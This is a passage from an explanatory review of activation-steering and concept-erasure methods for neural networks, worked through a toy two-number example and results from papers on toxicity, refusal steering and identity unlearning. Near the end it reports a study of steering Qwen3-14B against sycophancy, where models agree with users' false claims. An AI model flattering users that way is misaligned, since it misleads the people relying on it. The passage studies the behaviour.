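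Luo, Ding and colleagues tested PaCE on two sizes of Llama 2, with prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the unedited models. In all nine categories of harm, the larger model's responses were safer with PaCE than with prompting, projection or a fixed subtraction. PaCE also damaged other abilities less than projection and subtraction did. The smaller model's MMLU accuracy was 43.4% without an edit, 37.1% with PaCE, 34.1% with projection and 29.0% with subtraction.

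The safety comparison is uneven because PaCE removed 50 concepts and the other edits removed only "harmful". Extending the removal to the top 50 concepts raised PaCE's safety score from 65.1% to 76.5%, the largest gain from any step in its design. The MMLU result is more convincing evidence of a narrow edit, since PaCE hurt MMLU performance less than the other edits did, even though it removed more concepts. However, PaCE increased the time per token in the smaller model from 0.041 to 0.119 seconds.

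Later work used the same decomposition for other purposes. *Concept Lancet* (2025) edits images by replacing one concept's direction with another's while keeping the original weight. In the example, replacing v with (0, 1) would turn h into 1.25 × (0, 1) + 1.25u = (1.25, 1.25). *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) builds its dictionary from pairs of images and captions, because PaCE's synthetic texts contain no visual information.

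Dropping the residual can itself change a model's prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, also tried SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds the activation from the weighted concepts alone. With the image classifier VGG19, the rebuilt activation often changed the prediction even when they had erased nothing, so they stopped using SpLiCE with that network.

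### Protecting amounts or protecting readings

Canizales and colleagues define a narrow edit differently. Their own method makes the smallest change to an activation that sets its dot product with the unwanted concept's direction to zero and keeps its dot products with all other concept directions the same. For h = (2, 1), the edited activation must have a dot product of 0 with v and 2 with u, and the only activation that meets both conditions is (2, −1.5).

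*OrthoEraser* (2026) combines the two ideas. It estimates the unwanted concept's share, drops the part along protected directions, and subtracts the rest. Here the share is 1.25v = (0.75, 1). Dropping the part along u leaves (0, 1), and subtracting that at full strength gives (2, 0).

| Edit | h′ | Amounts of v and u | Readings along v and u | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2 and 2 | 0.73 |
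| Orthogonal projection | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.75 and 1.25 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Subtract the share | (1.25, 0) | 0 and 1.25 | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Subtract the share except along u | (2, 0) | 0 and 2 | 1.2 and 2 | 0.73 |
| Zero the reading along v, keep the one along u | (2, −1.5) | −1.88 and 3.13 | 0 and 2 | 0.73 |

Whether an edit leaves the second concept unchanged depends on how later layers read that concept. If they use the dot product with u, only the last two edits leave it unchanged. If they use the amount of the concept, projection and subtracting the share leave it unchanged, and the last edit raises it from 1.25 to 3.13.

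Protecting readings can also require a large edit. The edited activation (2, −1.5) is 2.5 units from h, and its second coordinate is negative, which never happens in the four inputs used earlier. Protecting every reading becomes impossible once the protected directions span the whole space, because their readings then determine the activation completely, so any edit changes at least one of them.

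### Editing only when the concept is present

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out that ordinary steering changes the activations for every input, whether or not the input shows the unwanted behaviour. A gate measures the activation first and edits it only if the concept is present.

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, use a gate to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 from depicting a particular person, while still letting it depict similar people. They edit the part of the model that encodes the prompt, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each person, they compare prompts that name the person with prompts that do not, and select the 48 features that best distinguish the two sets. At each token position, these features give a unit direction d, which points from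 the average m without the name to the average with it. The current features z then become

z′ = z − s max(0, (z − m) · d) d

The strength s is between 0 and 1. If z has no more of the concept than the average prompt without it, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit moves the reading a fraction s of the way back to that average. Like Simai and colleagues' toxicity edit, this edit avoids reconstruction error by passing only the change back to the model.

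In the two-number network, the inputs without the concept are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and their average reading along v is 0.6. At full strength, the bounded edit moves (2, 1) to (1.16, −0.12), which has a reading of 0.6, and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. It also moves (2, 0) to (1.64, −0.48), even though that input lacks the concept. The bound limits the size of this mistake, but only a separate direction for detecting the concept would avoid it.

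Sparse features should overlap less than raw activations, and a direct comparison gives some support for editing them instead. Shivam and colleagues applied the same bounded edit to both. Editing raw activations removed the target slightly better (0.399 against 0.387 on their erasure measure), but it changed pictures of similar people more, with a face similarity to the originals of 0.722 against 0.848 for sparse features.

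The main test removed eight celebrities from an image model, one at a time, and checked the effect on four similar people for each. Face-recognition software compared the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's. Average similarity was 0.16 for the removed person and 0.76 for the others. The edit also had little effect on pictures for 10,000 ordinary captions.

The unedited model's pictures of the same person from different prompts had similarities of only 0.15 to 0.66, so a low score means little for someone the model could not draw consistently. The software also found no face in 21% of the pictures of removed people. Shivam and colleagues chose the layer and the number of features using one of the eight celebrities. Their method narrowly beat the best alternative on their main combined score, 0.296 to 0.279, and led by more on the face-based version, 0.636 to 0.543.

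In language models, a gate usually acts on whole tokens. CAST adds the steering vector only when a token's activation is sufficiently aligned with a chosen direction. DSAS multiplies the vector by a probe's output. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates for each coordinate of the activation. The first permanently excludes coordinates that do not reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted text. The second allows the edit only when the coordinate's current value is more likely in unwanted text than in wanted text, assuming its values are normally distributed in each.

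They tested this by making Gemma-3 4B less toxic while letting perplexity rise by at most 5% and the average probability of the right answer on MMLU fall by at most 3%. Without steering, 6.52% of continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the coordinate gates reduced it to 0.48%. Gains were smaller in other tests. When they suppressed seven concepts, such as clouds and babies, in Qwen-3 1.7B, the concepts still appeared 66% as often as before with DSAS and 59% as often with the coordinate gates added. These are the best results over all the steering strengths they tried, so chance may have inflated some of the differences.

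Gating coordinates separately can also change the direction of an edit. In the two-number network, the first coordinate averages 1.6 for inputs with the concept and 1 for inputs without it. The input (0.6, 0.8) contains the concept, but its first coordinate is closer to the average without it. The gate would therefore block the change to the first coordinate and allow only the change to the second, giving (0.6, 0) and leaving the class probability the same.

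A gate can also depend on how familiar a prompt is. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering when an activation already matches the desired behaviour, and switches it off for prompts unlike the examples used to build the edit. This avoids steering where there is little evidence about its effects, but the edit may miss an unwanted concept expressed in an unfamiliar way.

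### Rotating instead of adding

Adding v to h = (2, 1) increases its length from 2.24 to 3.16. Rotating an activation changes its direction but not its length, which should keep it closer to what later layers normally receive. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates activations within a plane that contains the concept direction and leaves their components perpendicular to the plane unchanged.

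Rotation can still weaken other concepts in the plane of rotation. Turning (2, 1) by about 27 degrees lines it up with v and gives (1.34, 1.79). The reading along v rises from 2 to 2.24, but the reading along u falls from 2 to 1.34, and the class probability drops from 0.73 to 0.58. Because rotation keeps the length fixed, strengthening one concept has to weaken something else. Adding v to (2, 1) instead raises the class probability to 0.83. The same rotation would turn (0, 1) away from v, reducing its reading along v from 0.8 to 0.45.

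The formula used in *Angular Steering*, as Dang and Ngo print it, preserves length, although they argue that it doesn't. It replaces the part of the activation inside the plane with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle. Every activation therefore ends up at the same angle within the plane, whereas Dang and Ngo's formula rotates every activation by the same amount. For example, the older formula would make (2, 1) and (1, −2) identical, since both have length 2.24, but the newer one keeps them at right angles.

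Their other change is to edit a layer only if the average activations with and without the concept have readings of opposite sign along the concept direction. This rule can skip useful layers, because the signs depend on where zero happens to be. In the two-number network, the average readings along v are 1.6 and 0.6, so the rule would skip the layer even though the difference in means is exactly v.

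The combination preserved abilities well. Dang and Ngo steered how readily eight models refuse requests, then tested each method at the setting that changed this behaviour most. Unsteered, Gemma 2 2B scored 54% on a short MMLU test and 70% on a short mathematics test. It scored 54% and 69% with their method, 13% and 8% with an adaptive version of Angular Steering, and zero on both with plain addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method and the adaptive version did about equally well. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large drops in Gemma are far too big to be chance.

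### Limiting the change in output

An editor can also limit how far steering moves the model's predictions, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an outcome has probability p before the edit and q after it, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several steering strengths and uses the largest one that keeps the divergence for the next token below a threshold.

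For h = (2, 1), adding v at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 gives divergences of 0.008, 0.032 and 0.115, so 1 is the largest of these strengths that keeps the divergence below a threshold of 0.05. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead uses derivatives of the later layers to bound the divergence that a step of a given size can cause.

A limit on the divergence treats intended and unintended changes alike, so a tight one can prevent the steering from working. It also does not restrict changes that leave the next token unaffected. In the two-number network, a step of any size along (0, 1) has a divergence of zero, however unnatural the activation becomes. The divergence on unrelated prompts is a better measure of side effects, because the edit should change nothing there.

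### Choosing a strength under a capability budget

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes how steering strength is currently chosen as ad hoc tuning. Raj instead sets an explicit limit on lost accuracy and tests whether the chosen settings stay within it on new questions.

He steers seven behaviours up and down in four models, which gives 56 cases. For each behaviour, he first chooses the layer where steering works best, then tries strengths from −2 to 2. He tests each strength on three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. For each benchmark, he estimates a 95% interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is acceptable only if the lower ends of all three intervals stay within the allowed drop in accuracy. He then picks the acceptable strength that changes the behaviour most, or zero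 if none helps.

He then repeats the tests on questions he has not used, without changing that setting. He keeps the setting if it still changes the behaviour reliably and again meets the budget on all three benchmarks.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived new tests | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

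The survival rate leaves out cases where no steering was acceptable. Across all 56 cases, the method found a setting that survived in 16% with the strictest budget and 71% with the middle one. Loosening the budget further added only three cases.

With a budget of 1 point, the effect on behaviour was reproducible in 23 of the 24 settings. The failures came from the benchmarks, though not necessarily because steering did more damage on the new questions. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers and corrects as many as it spoils, the true loss is zero, but the 95% interval still extends to about −1 point. Such a setting could pass one test and fail the next. Raj acknowledges that statistical uncertainty may explain part of the low survival rate. Larger benchmarks would make a strict budget more useful.

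A budget also limits only the kinds of damage it measures. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two measures it did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points, though with only 64 problems, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%. Someone who needs a model to do arithmetic should therefore include an arithmetic test in the budget.

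The benchmark that set the limit also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the others, so using only one benchmark would have missed some of the losses.

### What control directions rule out

A setting can stay within budget and still work for the wrong reason. Raj compared each of his 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind:

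- **Random directions of the same length.** If these worked as well, any disturbance of that size would do, and the concept direction would have no special role.
- **Directions from shuffled labels.** These use the same pairs of examples, but swap the two members of each pair at random before averaging. If they worked as well, the effect could come from the examples or the extraction procedure without the labels mattering.
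- **Random directions matched for off-target change.** Later layers may largely ignore a random direction, so equal length does not mean equal disruption. Raj rescales each random direction until it changes predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviours as much as the real vector does, as measured by KL divergence. If these worked as well, the effect could come from general disruption.

All three kinds of control had almost no effect on average, but individual directions varied. The real vector beat at least 97.5% of the same-length random directions in 96% of settings. It beat that share of the KL-matched directions in 84% of settings, and of the label-shuffled directions in only 72%.

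*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains why shuffled labels can be a demanding control. If every pair of examples differs by exactly v, swapping some pairs makes their differences −v, so the average is still a multiple of v. Rescaled to the length of v, it is either v or −v. Half the shuffled directions, which are supposed to be meaningless, would therefore be identical to the real one. The average effect of all the shuffled directions would still be close to zero because the two halves cancel. Using more pairs does not solve this problem.

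Luo, Liang and Xuan built a vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared it with 960 control directions, all matched for off-target change. The random directions were almost perpendicular to the vector, but a quarter of the 320 label-shuffled ones had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. Four of the shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8. A shuffled direction that works may therefore be a near copy of the real vector, so researchers should report how similar the two are.

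Outperforming random directions is also limited evidence. The random directions had 26% of the real vector's effect on average, and controls with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73%. The experiment shows that direction matters, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well. It covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

None of these controls tests whether the edit changes the right behaviour. Luo, Liang and Xuan also steered two models on factual questions and scored each model in two ways. In all four tests, steering against sycophancy improved the score when the user stated something false. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as though steering made the model disagree with users rather than correct their mistakes. They could see this only because they had asked each question twice, once with a mistaken user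 and once with a correct one.
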